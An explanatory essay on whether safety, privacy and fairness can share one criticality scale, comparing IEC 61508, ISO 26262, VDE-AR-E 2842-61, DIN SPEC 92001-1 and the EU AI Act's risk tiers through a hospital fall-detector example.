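# Can safety, privacy and ethics share one criticality scale?

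## Criticality levels, trust properties and what it means to combine them

A criticality level grades how much is at stake if a system fails. Engineers assign it early in a project, and it determines how strict the requirements on the system will be. A function whose failure could kill people gets a high level, which requires more testing, more review and a narrower choice of methods. Safety engineers have worked this way for decades, and more recently standards bodies and legislators have applied the idea to artificial intelligence, where safety is only one concern among several. An AI system can leak personal data or treat one group of people worse than another without injuring anybody. In standards, *trustworthiness* means whichever set of such properties a project takes on, and a few schemes give the whole set one level. The German application rule VDE-AR-E 2842-61 has a one-dimensional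 Trustworthiness Performance Level (TPL). The European Union's AI Act has risk tiers that cover health, safety and fundamental rights together. Whether one scale can cover all these properties depends a good deal on what such scales did in safety engineering.

### The levels of IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, which concerns the risks that arise when electrical and electronic systems malfunction. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which 4 is the strictest. According to the safety consultant Redmill in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, the principle behind them is that the more important a job is, the more reliable the thing doing it should be. For example, if a pressure vessel in a chemical plant could burst, engineers estimate the risk, decide what risk is tolerable, and use a safety function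 such as an automatic shut-down to close the gap between the two. The size of the gap determines the function's SIL.

Each SIL stands for a band of tolerable failure. The bands come in two sets because some safety functions run all the time, while others are needed only in an emergency that happens at most once a year.

| SIL | Function needed once a year or less: probability that it fails when needed | Function in constant or frequent use: dangerous failures per hour |
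|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Each step up the SIL scale cuts the permitted rate of dangerous failures by a factor of ten. At the highest rate each level allows, a function running non-stop may fail dangerously about once in 11 years at SIL 1 and about once in 11,000 years at SIL 4. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of the Copenhagen Metro, where the interlocking, which keeps trains off conflicting routes, is SIL 4 and the management of the vehicle doors is SIL 3.

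Numbers like these suit hardware because parts wear out at random and engineers can measure how often. Software faults come from mistakes in specification or design rather than wear, and nobody can run a test long enough to demonstrate one failure in 11,000 years. Developers therefore rely on rigorous methods instead of measured failure rates. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) describes how they apply increasingly rigorous techniques to meet a SIL. Even SIL 1 requires a quality system, documented development, thorough verification and independent assessment, and higher levels require more. Tables in the standard match methods to levels, and some methods are recommended only at the lower ones. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (Sovrano and Masetti, 2022) notes that the tables mark AI itself as "not recommended" from SIL 2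 upwards.

Redmill draws the arrangement as a bow tie, with a risk assessment narrowing to a single grade on the left and the grade fanning out into development methods and management processes on the right. Developers have to get any information the grade leaves out from another source.

### The levels of ISO 26262

ISO 26262 is the adaptation of IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Its Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs) run from A, the least strict, to D. Engineers take a hazardous event, such as a car accelerating by itself in a traffic jam, and rate it on three factors, whose classes Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, lists as follows:

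- **Severity** runs from S1 (light and moderate injuries) through S2 (life-threatening, survival probable) to S3 (life-threatening, survival uncertain).
- **Exposure**, the likelihood of being in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, runs from E1 (very low) to E4 (high).
- **Controllability** runs from C1 (simple to control) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

A table then converts the three ratings into a level. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes a shortcut, which is to add the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower gets no ASIL, only ordinary quality management. Of the 36 combinations, one leads to D and half lead to no ASIL.

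So an ASIL reflects exposure and controllability as well as severity, although people often read it as a grade of severity alone. Van Eikema Hommes (2016), in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, a study for the US road safety regulator, considers a car that leaves a highway on a tight curve with its adaptive cruise control on. The radar may stop detecting the vehicle ahead, and the car may run into it. The severity is S3, the exposure E2 and the controllability C1 at most, since the driver can brake. The sum is 6, which is too low for any ASIL even though the crash is potentially fatal. The final level could still be higher, because the standard requires engineers to use the worst driving situation for each hazard. Van Eikema Hommes suggests grading by severity alone where valid statistics on the other factors are missing. The aviation software standard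 DO-178C already grades by severity alone.

Looking up a level in the table is mechanical, but the ratings that go into it require judgment. In *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), pairs of functional-safety engineers reviewed 3,000 hazard cases from the car industry and agreed on about 90% of the annotations before a senior colleague settled the rest. That is good agreement, though all the cases concerned one type of malfunction and the reviewers had trained together on the definitions. But *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) notes that engineers may rate exposure by how often a situation occurs or by how long it lasts, and that switching between the two can change the score entirely. Cost also influences the result, since by Krisper's account a drop from D to C halves the development effort.

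The distance between a looked-up level and a calculated one shows in an example from Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, which describes the safety work behind a BMW system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road in traffic jams. The figures are illustrative. Once every 50 hours, the car in front swerves around a vehicle that has stopped half in the lane. If the system does not react, a collision is certain, and one collision in ten causes a serious injury of the kind under study. Without any protection, that makes

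0.02 per hour × 1 × 0.1 = 0.002 injuries per hour.

If the tolerable rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour, the system may fail to react in at most 5 out of 10 million such encounters. The ISO 26262 table does not include that number. The ratings S3, E2 and C3 sum to 8, which corresponds to ASIL B, the second lowest of the four levels.

Later schemes have mostly adopted the table without the calculation. But the table's factors are also specific to a particular setting. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) note in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* that controllability assumes an attentive driver, so it cannot apply directly to a driverless car. Controllability is even harder to define for a patient whose medical file is already on the internet.

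### Three things that people call a level

A hospital's purchasing department might hear "level 3" from an engineer, a salesperson and a lawyer, and each would mean something different.

An engineer who calls a function SIL 3 means that it matters so much that it must meet the requirements of SIL 3. A salesperson who offers "a SIL 3 pump" means that the pump is good. Redmill objects to this second usage because a SIL is a target for a function in a particular application. Following the prescribed process produces evidence that a system is safe, but it does not prove that the system has reached the target failure rate, which can almost never be proved for software. The two senses are easy to confuse. Sovrano and Masetti write that a higher SIL means a greater risk of failure, but that holds, at best, for the danger that the safety function guards against, since the function itself has to fail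 less often at a higher SIL.

To a lawyer, a criticality level is a set of duties. The 2021 draft of the AI Act, which Sovrano and Masetti compare with IEC 61508, classed a tool that ranks job applicants as high-risk because that use was on a list. The listing brought obligations on risk management, data and documentation, which were the same however good the tool was.

### The properties under the umbrella

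Redmill also objects that a SIL does not identify which quality of the system matters. This objection bears directly on scales meant to cover more than safety. An emergency radio link can tolerate brief interruptions but not a long outage, so availability matters more than reliability. In one incident, an air traffic control system crashed after a momentary loss of power and took about an hour to recover. A high SIL is a reason for confidence in a system's reliability, but not in its ability to recover quickly. Redmill also thought it misguided to use SILs outside safety at all, because the S stands for "safety".

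In the scheme that became the German rule, Putzer and Wozniak (2020, *A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems*) instead treat trustworthiness as a set of properties that each project chooses for itself. They warn that these properties can conflict. The entries in the table come from their list, except for fairness, which they include under ethics.

| Property | What a failure means |
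|---|---|
| Safety | Somebody suffers an injury or dies |
| Security | An attacker reads, alters or blocks something |
| Privacy | Information about a person reaches people or serves purposes it should not |
| Fairness | The system serves or judges some groups worse than others without good reason |
| Ethical compliance | The system wrongs somebody, for instance by deceiving them, even if the law permits it |
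| Legal compliance | The maker or operator breaks the law |
| Reliability | The system stops working correctly during use |
| Availability | The system is down when somebody needs it |
| Maintainability | Nobody can repair or update the system in reasonable time |
| Usability | People cannot operate the system or misread what it shows |
| Intended functionality | The system works as designed, but the design does not do the job |

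Some of these, such as injury, are harms in themselves, while others, such as poor reliability, can lead to harm. One break-in at a hospital could count as a security failure, a privacy failure and, if it disables an alarm, a safety failure.

Safety failures, privacy losses and unfairness also differ in how well they can be counted. A safety failure is usually an event with a date and a victim, so a hospital can record unnoticed falls per thousand patient-days. A privacy loss often has no such event. A camera in a bedroom intrudes on the patient while working exactly as designed, so there is no malfunction to include in a failure rate. Copied footage may circulate for years without the patient learning of it. The hospital can count the breaches it discovers, but that count is a poor measure of what exposure meant to the people concerned. Unfairness is hard to count because it appears only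 when somebody compares many patients, and a measured gap between two groups still leaves open whether the gap is unjust. Dangerous software failures are hard to count too, but everybody agrees on what they would be counting.

### Scales and comparisons

The type of scale determines which comparisons and calculations a rating supports. Krisper uses Stevens's classification of scales. On an *ordinal* scale, the grades have only an order, as with school marks. On an *interval* scale, the distances between values are also meaningful. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A *ratio* scale adds a true zero, so multiples also make sense, as with weight or failures per hour. The SIL numbers 1 to 4 are ordinal labels, but the failure rates behind them form a ratio scale. The failure rate allowed at SIL 4 is a hundredth of the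 rate allowed at SIL 2, not half.

Adding or multiplying ordinal grades has no defined meaning, because the digits only stand for words like "moderate" and "high". Krisper's example of the problem is failure mode and effects analysis, a common engineering method for ranking possible faults. Its severity scale ranks annoyances, loss of secondary functions, loss of primary functions and safety failures in one sequence from 1 to 10. This ranking already compares different kinds of harm before engineers multiply the severity grade by other grades.

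ISO 26262 also adds ordinal grades, but with some justification. Krisper describes the standard's classes as logarithmic, and adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the quantities they represent. The sum therefore roughly tracks the product of how often the situation arises, how likely people are to fail to avoid the harm, and how bad the harm is. A privacy grade of 3 has no agreed quantity behind it.

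Two values are *incommensurable* when no common unit measures both. Two options are *incomparable* when neither is better and they are not equally good, which is a much stronger claim. No unit measures both a bruise and the publication of someone's psychiatric records, yet almost everyone would call the second worse, so a ranking doesn't always require a common unit. Incomparability would prevent a ranking, but philosophers disagree about whether it ever occurs.

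### Two fall detectors

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two designs for an automatic alarm that detects when patients fall in their rooms. Design A uses video cameras. It misses very few falls, but it films people in bed and while they undress. Design B uses pressure sensors in the floor. It records only movement, but it misses some slow falls and works somewhat less well for very light patients. A review panel rates the risks of each design from 1 (negligible) to 4 (severe).

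| | Safety | Privacy | Unequal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design A (video cameras) | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Design B (floor pressure sensors) | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Kept separate, the ratings form a *profile*, a list with one entry for each property. Design A does better on safety and equal treatment, and design B does better on privacy. The hospital needs a combination rule to get a single criticality level for each design, and this raises three questions.

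1. Can the panel rate the harms alike? The 4 for filming patients would have to mean as much as a 4 for injuring them.
2. Can any rule combine the ratings? Its result would have to reflect the risks themselves, and not just the digits that the panel happened to use as labels.
3. Does one level lead to the right measures? Design A needs blurred images and early deletion, design B needs better sensors, and a bare "level 3" on both would tell the engineers neither.

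## A single level for every trust property in VDE-AR-E 2842-61

VDE-AR-E 2842-61 is an application rule, a type of technical guideline, published by VDE, the German association for electrical, electronic and information technologies. It covers *autonomous/cognitive systems*, which can pursue a goal and adapt to a situation without a person controlling every step. The definition concerns behaviour rather than technology. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy for makers of medical devices, reads it as excluding software that uses AI to detect cancer on a CT scan. A fall alarm that only reports what it detects might be excluded too. So suppose the hospital mounts its cameras on a robot that patrols the ward at night, looks for patients who have fallen and calls a nurse.

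VDE's *Trustworthy AI* (2023), the announcement of the finished rule, explains that the "61" in the name refers to IEC 61508. The Bavarian research institute fortiss, which led the development, interviewed Henrik Putzer, who co-chaired the working group, in *Artificial intelligence*. He says the group took IEC 61508 as a core, added a level of analysis for the people and machines around the system, and extended the analysis of malfunctions to matters such as IT security and safe use.

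| Part | Subject | Edition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Terms and concepts | July 2021 |
| 2 | Management | June 2021 |
| 3 | Development at solution level (the system in its surroundings) | July 2025 |
| 4 | Development at system level | July 2025 |
| 5 | Development at technology level (hardware, software, AI) | July 2025 |
| 6 | After release | June 2021 |

VDE completed the six parts, which total almost 600 pages, in September 2023. The July 2025 editions of parts 3 to 5 are the English texts of VDE's *Development and trustworthiness of autonomous/cognitive systems* (2025). VDE planned an application guide as part 7 but put it on hold. The Johner Institute regrets this because users have to work out for themselves how the abstract concepts apply to their product.

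### Each project chooses its own properties

Under the definition of trustworthiness in part 1, a project must keep the same set of properties throughout once it has chosen them. According to the Johner Institute, which quotes the definition, the person responsible for the solution level chooses the properties and must consider the users' requirements and the applicable regulations. The definition's examples include safety, security, usability and ethical compliance, and it does not rank them. Privacy is not among the examples, but the list is open, so a project could add it or treat it as legal compliance. *Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems*, the October 2020 edition of the paper by Putzer and Wozniak behind the rule, does list privacy.

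Fixing the set early stops a team from dropping a property once it becomes expensive. But two makers of the same ward robot could start with different sets, one with privacy and one without, and the levels they assign would then cover different things. Makers could also include the same property but define it differently. In the fortiss interview, Putzer's example of fairness is that an automated car should have no advantage over human drivers in traffic. A hospital would more likely mean that the robot detects falls equally well for all patients.

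### From a hazard to a level and back

The path from a hazard to a TPL has five steps, which the ward robot can illustrate.

1. The team describes the robot together with the nurses, patients and rooms around it. Putzer and Wozniak call this the *solution level* and locate most hazards there, because hazards usually come from placing a system in an environment. A robot that films an empty storeroom harms nobody.
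2. The team looks for hazards under each chosen property and assesses the risks. The rule leaves room for methods from other standards here. For the robot, the hazards could include a missed fall, footage that reaches outsiders, and worse detection of very small patients.
3. The team sets trustworthiness goals and chooses measures to meet them. "Only the nurse on duty can see the footage" could be a goal, and encryption could be one of the measures. Goals also carry attributes that constrain the measures, such as how quickly the robot has to detect a fault.
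4. Each trustworthiness requirement receives a TPL. Engineers then pass the requirements and their levels down from the robot to its subsystems and finally to single components, sometimes splitting a requirement between components on the way.
5. The developers of an AI component receive its requirements with the TPLs, build the component and hand it back with an *uncertainty confidence indicator* (UCI).

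For the last step, developers follow an *AI blueprint*, a template process for one type of AI. Putzer and Wozniak's example for neural networks has developers prepare data, design the network, train it and test it in several rounds on separate data. Hardware and software need no blueprint because part 5 refers their developers to existing standards, according to the draft summary in AI Standards Hub's *VDE-AR-E 2842-61-5* (2022).

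The TPL is a requirement, while the UCI indicates how trustworthy the component has turned out, given the methods, metrics and measures that went into it. The scheme therefore separates requirement from result, which a salesperson confuses by offering "a SIL 3 pump". In the February 2020 version of the paper, Putzer and Wozniak called the UCI λ_AI, after λ, the symbol for hardware failures in ISO 26262, and noted that it would need a different calculation. They had renamed it by October. Both versions leave its definition to later papers, so they don't explain which UCI would satisfy which TPL.

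The evidence Putzer describes in the fortiss interview suggests what a UCI might reflect. Developers can check whether the training data covers every type of road user and every kind of weather, and they can count how often a network mistakes a bush for a person. They can also produce heat maps that mark which parts of an image influenced the output. In one project, these showed that a network recognised pedestrians mainly by their feet, which is a serious weakness when people walk behind parked cars. All of this evidence concerns correct recognition, so a network could do well on all these checks even if the robot kept its footage for years.

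### Why the level has one dimension

Putzer and Wozniak give a practical reason for a single dimension. During the analysis, a team has to handle several quantities, including integrity (roughly, how dependably a function works), assurance (roughly, how strong the evidence for that is), aleatoric uncertainty (due to chance) and epistemic uncertainty (due to missing knowledge). Somebody who implements a single software unit uses none of these directly, but needs to know what performance the unit must reach. Anyone who wants to know where a requirement came from can trace it back to the analysis.

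This is a reasonable account of how programmers work. The programmer of the code that blurs faces in the robot's footage, for example, needs to know how many faces the code may miss and how thoroughly to test it. It makes little difference whether the requirement came from a data protection law or the hospital's ethics committee. The origin matters more when an image is ambiguous. Blurring the doubtful area protects privacy but could hide a patient lying on the floor. The programmer can't decide what to do from the level alone, and has to rely on the wording of the requirement or trace it back to its origin.

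The argument also applies only to implementation. A team still has to derive one level from several properties during the analysis, and Putzer and Wozniak warn that combining properties at this stage needs special care, particularly when combining integrity with assurance or one type of uncertainty with the other. They don't explain what that care involves.

Neither version of their paper contains a combination rule for the TPL, and neither do the fortiss interview, the Johner Institute's guide or VDE's public descriptions of the parts. VDE sells the full text, so only buyers can see any procedure in it. A patient or a hospital could not use the public accounts to check how a manufacturer arrived at a TPL. The Johner Institute, writing before all the parts were out, also complained that the series did not define "risk" or "hazard", and a team would need both definitions before it could rate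 anything.

Each TPL belongs to a requirement rather than to the robot as a whole, so the team has to combine analyses only when a requirement serves several properties. A requirement to delete footage after an hour may serve privacy alone, in which case its TPL could come from the privacy analysis without any contribution from safety. Control over who can log in to the robot serves both privacy and safety, since an intruder could watch the patients or switch off the alarm.

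Even if each requirement served only one property, a level would have to mean the same thing for every property. Developers who receive a privacy requirement and a safety requirement with the same TPL will treat them as equally demanding, so whoever assigned those levels has compared a privacy loss with an injury, perhaps without noticing.

### The simpler rule of DIN SPEC 92001-1

In April 2019 DIN, the German national standards institute, published DIN SPEC 92001-1, which needs no such comparison. It sorts AI modules into two classes. According to DIN's brochure *Ensuring AI quality*, a module is high-risk if its use makes it relevant to safety, security, privacy or ethics. All other modules are low-risk and face less stringent recommendations.

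For a high-risk module, developers either may not deviate from the quality requirements or have to justify the deviation. The English brochure mistakenly describes deviations as "either permitted" or in need of justification. The German original, DIN's *KI-Qualität sichern*, reads "nicht gestattet" (not permitted), and DIN's English press release matches it.

The rule combines the properties with "or", so relevance to one is enough and nobody has to weigh a privacy loss against an injury. The procedure is also short. The section on risk evaluation takes up about one page, according to the table of contents of DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

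The rule is simple, but it hardly separates one case from another. Both of the hospital's original fall detectors, the robot and a ventilator controller would be high-risk, and so, probably, would a shopping site's recommendation engine that uses personal data. The rating depends on whether a property is relevant, not on how much harm a failure would do. It also depends heavily on how people describe the use. The brochure's example of a harmless, low-risk application is the automatic classification of text and images, but the ward robot also classifies images and would be high-risk.

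A second weakness is that a module put in the strict class for privacy reasons may not have to meet any privacy requirements. DIN SPEC 92001-1 organises quality under three "pillars": functionality and performance, robustness, and comprehensibility. None of them is about privacy. The specification does stress preventing bias during conception and development, and its second part contains the detailed requirements. Unless those include privacy measures, a module that is high-risk only because it handles medical records would have to meet stricter requirements for accuracy and robustness, although the patients' main worry is who can read the records.

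### One level, different measures

The same problem could affect the TPL. A SIL is useful because it determines which measures to take. Measures that suit safety may or may not help with other properties, depending on how the harm comes about.

Redundancy is a good test because engineers often use it to meet strict safety requirements. Suppose the robot has two independent cameras, each of which misses one fall in 100. If either camera can raise the alarm, a fall goes unnoticed only when both miss it, which happens once in 10,000 falls. Now suppose that each camera also has a 1 in 100 chance per year of leaking its footage. One leak is enough to expose a patient, so the yearly chance of exposure is

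1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0199,

or about 2 in 100. The second camera has cut the rate of missed falls by a factor of 100 and has almost doubled the privacy risk.

Failure-rate targets have a different limitation. Suppose the robot may miss at most 1% of falls. Very small patients account for 5% of all falls, and the robot detects them badly because few people of their size appeared in its training data. It misses 10.5% of their falls and 0.5% of everyone else's. The overall rate is

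0.05 × 10.5% + 0.95 × 0.5% = 1%,

so the robot meets its target although small patients are 21 times as likely to lie on the floor unnoticed. A stricter target would help them somewhat. At an overall limit of 0.1%, the robot could miss at most 2% of their falls. But it could still serve them far worse than everyone else, and the smaller the group, the weaker this protection becomes.

Analysts will find such a gap only if they look for it. A later DIN technical specification, DIN/TS 92004 (2024), includes separate steps for bias in the risk analysis. Analysts identify the sensitive characteristics of groups that could be disadvantaged, measure the bias in the data and check whether it is legally relevant. Lowering the permitted failure rate does not lead to any of these steps.

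The table compares the effect of five measures on the robot's three hazards.

| Measure | Missed falls | Exposed footage | Worse detection of small patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second independent camera | Far fewer | More likely | Little change if both cameras rely on the same training data |
| Stricter limit on missed falls | Fewer | No effect | Limits the gap loosely |
| Deletion of footage after an hour | No effect | Less to expose | No effect |
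| Separate tests for each group of patients | Can reveal a weakness | No effect | Reveals the gap |
| Independent review of requirements and tests | Helps | Helps | Helps |

### Can the level stand for rigour alone?

Independent review helps in every column. Defenders of the TPL could therefore reply that the level determines only how rigorous the work has to be, while the content of each requirement stays specific to its property. A high TPL on the deletion requirement would then require a precise specification of the deletion, thorough tests and an independent check, but not a second camera.

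This reply fits the fortiss interview, in which Putzer calls the rule "aspect-independent" and says developers can apply it to internal errors, outside attacks or ethical goals. The goals have to come from the part of society that uses the product, and the rule then helps engineers implement them and verify that they have done so. Harald Rueß, Putzer's colleague at fortiss, gives the example of a car that must hit either a child or an older woman, and thinks an engineer should not make that choice.

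The reply solves the redundancy problem, since nobody would have to apply a safety measure to a privacy requirement. But it fits less well with the reason for having one dimension. Putzer and Wozniak describe the TPL as a *performance* attribute, because performance is what an implementer needs to know. Performance has an obvious meaning for traffic sign recognition, and Rueß puts the rate needed for safety-critical use well above 99.9999%. The performance of a deletion routine is the share of files it deletes on time. But it is hard to say what performance would mean for a requirement that the robot respect patients' dignity. Each property therefore needs its own measure of performance, unless the TPL expresses only rigour, in which case the implementer still has to find the required performance somewhere else.

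Putzer's account of engineering history also supports a finer division. In the interview, Putzer says that software needed different methods from electronics, and that AI then introduced failures related to uncertainty, which need their own methods. The rule therefore treats hardware, software and AI separately. By the same reasoning, a data leak, an unfair result and a collision may need different methods even when they come from the same neural network. The rule partly allows for this by letting projects use analysis methods from other standards, but it leaves each project to choose suitable ones.

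Levels are hard to apply even within safety. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), a paper from the German ExamAI project, argues that attaching fixed measures to SILs can hardly carry over to machine learning. It proposes using an assurance case instead, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is good enough for its use. VDE-AR-E 2842-61 also requires an assurance case, which gives defenders of a single level their best answer. In it, the robot's makers can argue for privacy with evidence about access and deletion, and for fairness with separate results for each group. The TPL would only indicate how strong each argument has to be.

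That answer depends on good evidence for every property. When VDE announced the completed rule, it reported that Ralph Welge, the working group's other co-chair, had acknowledged gaps in the verification methods and called for research. A level that stands for rigour still affects where effort goes. If the robot's privacy requirements get a lower TPL than its safety requirements, they will get less testing and review, which is right only if the privacy risks are smaller. VDE's *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* avoids that judgment. It describes how far a product complies with certain values, independently of the product's risk, and sets no minimum.

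## How the EU AI Act puts safety and fundamental rights into the same risk tiers

Each project under VDE-AR-E 2842-61 chooses its own properties and sets its own levels. In the European Union's AI Act, legislators made most of these choices in advance, for whole kinds of use. The Act came into force in August 2024 and binds companies and public bodies directly. It protects health, safety and the fundamental rights in the EU's Charter, such as privacy, data protection and non-discrimination. A threat to any of these can put a system into the same strict tier, with largely the same requirements.

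In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus. The law firm Osborne Clarke shows the new wording beside the old in a marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, so debate about that tier still concerns the text of the law rather than experience of applying it.

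### From five criticality levels to four tiers

The EU's risk pyramid has a German forerunner. In October 2019, the Data Ethics Commission, an expert group set up by the federal government, published an *Opinion* that proposed five criticality levels for algorithmic systems. The levels were based on how likely a system was to cause harm and how severe the harm would be.

| Level | Potential for harm | Proposed response | Nearest tier in the AI Act |
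|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | No special measures | Minimal risk |
| 2 | Some | Transparency duties, risk assessments, checks after launch | Limited risk |
| 3 | Regular or significant | Possibly also approval before launch | High risk |
| 4 | Serious | Possibly also constant supervision through a live data link | High risk |
| 5 | Untenable | Full or partial ban | Unacceptable risk |

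The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, cited this proposal in a 2020 white paper on AI, although the white paper only separated high-risk uses from all others. The draft Act of 2021 went back to a pyramid of risk levels, and the Commission's *AI Act* page still shows four levels.

The tiers in the table correspond only loosely. The Data Ethics Commission wanted supervision to tighten step by step in the middle of the scale, where the Act has a single high-risk tier. The Act also assigns systems to tiers differently. It defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, which is close to the German test, but nobody has to estimate either to find a system's tier.

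### How a system gets its tier

Classification comes down to five questions.

1. Does Article 5 ban the practice?
2. Is the system a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment (Article 6(1))?
3. Does its use appear on the list in Annex III?
4. If so, does the exemption in Article 6(3) apply?
5. Do the transparency duties in Article 50 apply as well?

The European Commission counts nine banned practices, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The Omnibus added the ninth, which covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. That ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

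The EU AI Act can place a practice in its highest risk tier, and so ban it, for unfairness alone. It bans social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, even if nobody is injured. By contrast, it bans manipulative AI only if the manipulation causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The Act places emotion recognition in several tiers, depending on how it is used and sometimes on the purpose it serves. An employer may not use AI to infer employees' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons, so a safety purpose can lift a ban that protects workers' rights. Outside workplaces and schools, the same technology is usually high-risk, and whoever uses it must also inform the people exposed to it.

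#### Regulated products

The product route covers AI systems that are products regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or safety components of such products. It applies only if an independent body must assess the product before sale. The listed laws cover products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. A component counts as a safety component if it is meant to prevent or reduce danger, or if its failure would endanger people or property.

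The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) compare two systems for household heating. One optimises combustion in a gas appliance to save energy, but it is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire. The other plans heating times around the household's habits and is not a safety component, because the worst outcome is discomfort or a higher bill. Reputational harm and purely financial loss do not count as danger either.

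Although the Act protects fundamental rights, this route depends almost entirely on safety. The Omnibus made that clearer. A product no longer meets the second condition if it needs an outside assessment solely because of risks other than those to health and safety. The amendment's main example is radio interference, but under its wording, a product that needs the assessment only because of privacy risks would also fail the condition.

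The hospital's two fall detectors are both high-risk if the manufacturers sell them as medical devices in a class that needs outside assessment. If product law requires no such assessment, neither enters the high-risk tier this way. In both cases, the review panel's very different privacy grades for the two designs make no difference. The patrol robot is treated differently because it is a machine. As *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, the EU moved its machinery regulation to the part of Annex I for sectoral rules, so the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to AI in machines.

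#### Listed uses and the exemption

Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Most entries concern rights, such as filtering job applications, scoring exams, rating creditworthiness or examining asylum claims. Controlling the water supply mainly concerns safety, while ranking emergency calls concerns both safety and rights. Each entry describes a use without giving a figure for probability or severity. If the hospital's cameras recognised patients' faces to report who had fallen, they might count as remote biometric identification and so be high-risk under Annex III.

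A system on the list can still escape if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. This sounds like an invitation to assess the individual system, but the Act again works with kinds. The exemption applies if the system

- performs a narrow procedural task,
- improves the result of something a person has already done,
- detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing or influencing them, unless a person properly reviews its findings, or
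- does preparatory work for an assessment.

Sorting incoming job applications by vacancy is plausibly a narrow task. But a listed system is always high-risk if it *profiles* people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal characteristics such as performance at work, so a tool that ranks candidates will rarely qualify for the exemption. Providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, must document their reasons before relying on the exemption and must also register the system.

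The high-risk tier therefore has a combination rule without any arithmetic:

high-risk = (regulated product or safety component **and** outside assessment required) **or** (listed use **and** not exempt).

A system that qualifies by either route is high-risk, and qualifying by both does not put it in a higher tier. If a system's risks to safety, privacy and fairness each fall just short of what the legislators had in mind for high-risk systems, the three together do not make it high-risk.

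#### Transparency duties

Article 50 has applied since August 2026. Providers must ensure that people are told they are dealing with a chatbot, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic content in a machine-readable way. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it, with some exceptions. These duties apply on top of any others, although the Commission's pyramid labels these systems "limited risk", which suggests a separate tier below high risk. For example, a chatbot that interviews and ranks job applicants is high-risk, and applicants must also be told that it is a machine. Systems outside all these provisions have few obligations under the Act, but data protection and other laws still apply to them.

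### The case for sorting by kind

A list gives legal certainty. A company that plans to sell software for filtering job applications can find out before it writes any code that the product will be high-risk. It doesn't need a panel to rate severity, and no supervisory authority has to repeat the rating. Looking up a use also takes much less work than estimating how often a hiring tool will wrongly reject people and how much each rejection matters.

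The larger advantage for a scheme that covers several properties is that legislators could judge each use separately. They had to decide that filtering job applications and controlling a gas burner were each serious enough for strict rules, but not how many unfair rejections are as bad as one burn. DIN SPEC 92001-1 has the same advantage, but the Act's list is more selective, since it excludes a shopping site's recommendation engine.

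Classifying a system this way takes little work, but the result depends heavily on how the provider describes the system. A provider might try to change the tier by rewriting the manual, much as engineers in car safety can change a level by measuring exposure differently. The general part of the European Commission's draft guidelines is meant to prevent this. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything, the system's purpose includes high-risk uses unless the provider consistently excludes them. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them.

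The legal scholar Martin Ebers raises a more basic objection in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Ebers supports risk-based regulation but argues that important parts of the Act are not risk-based, because the categories do not come from an analysis of risks and benefits, rest on little empirical evidence and leave too little room for individual cases. For example, scoring a weekly vocabulary test and scoring a final exam both count as evaluating what somebody has learned, although far more depends on the exam. A dangerous use that nobody anticipated also stays off the Act's list until somebody amends it.

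Ebers also thinks that the Act contains the tools to correct this. Besides the exemption, the main one is Article 7, which lets the Commission change Annex III without a new law. It may add a use in one of the eight areas if the risk is at least equal to that of uses already on the list. The Commission has to consider eleven criteria:

- the system's intended purpose
- how widely people use it or are likely to
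- what data it processes, and how much
- how autonomously it acts and whether a person can override it
- harm it has already caused, or serious concerns about such harm
- how intense the harm could be and how many people it could affect
- whether those people can avoid depending on the result
- whether they are vulnerable or have less power than the user of the system
- whether anyone can easily correct or reverse the result
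- the size and likelihood of the benefits
- what protection and redress other laws already provide

So benefits do count when the list changes, which partly answers Ebers. But the criteria have no weights, and nearly every candidate for the list will get the same answer on one of them, reversibility. This is because only uses with results that harm health, safety or fundamental rights are candidates, and under Article 7 such results never count as easily reversible.

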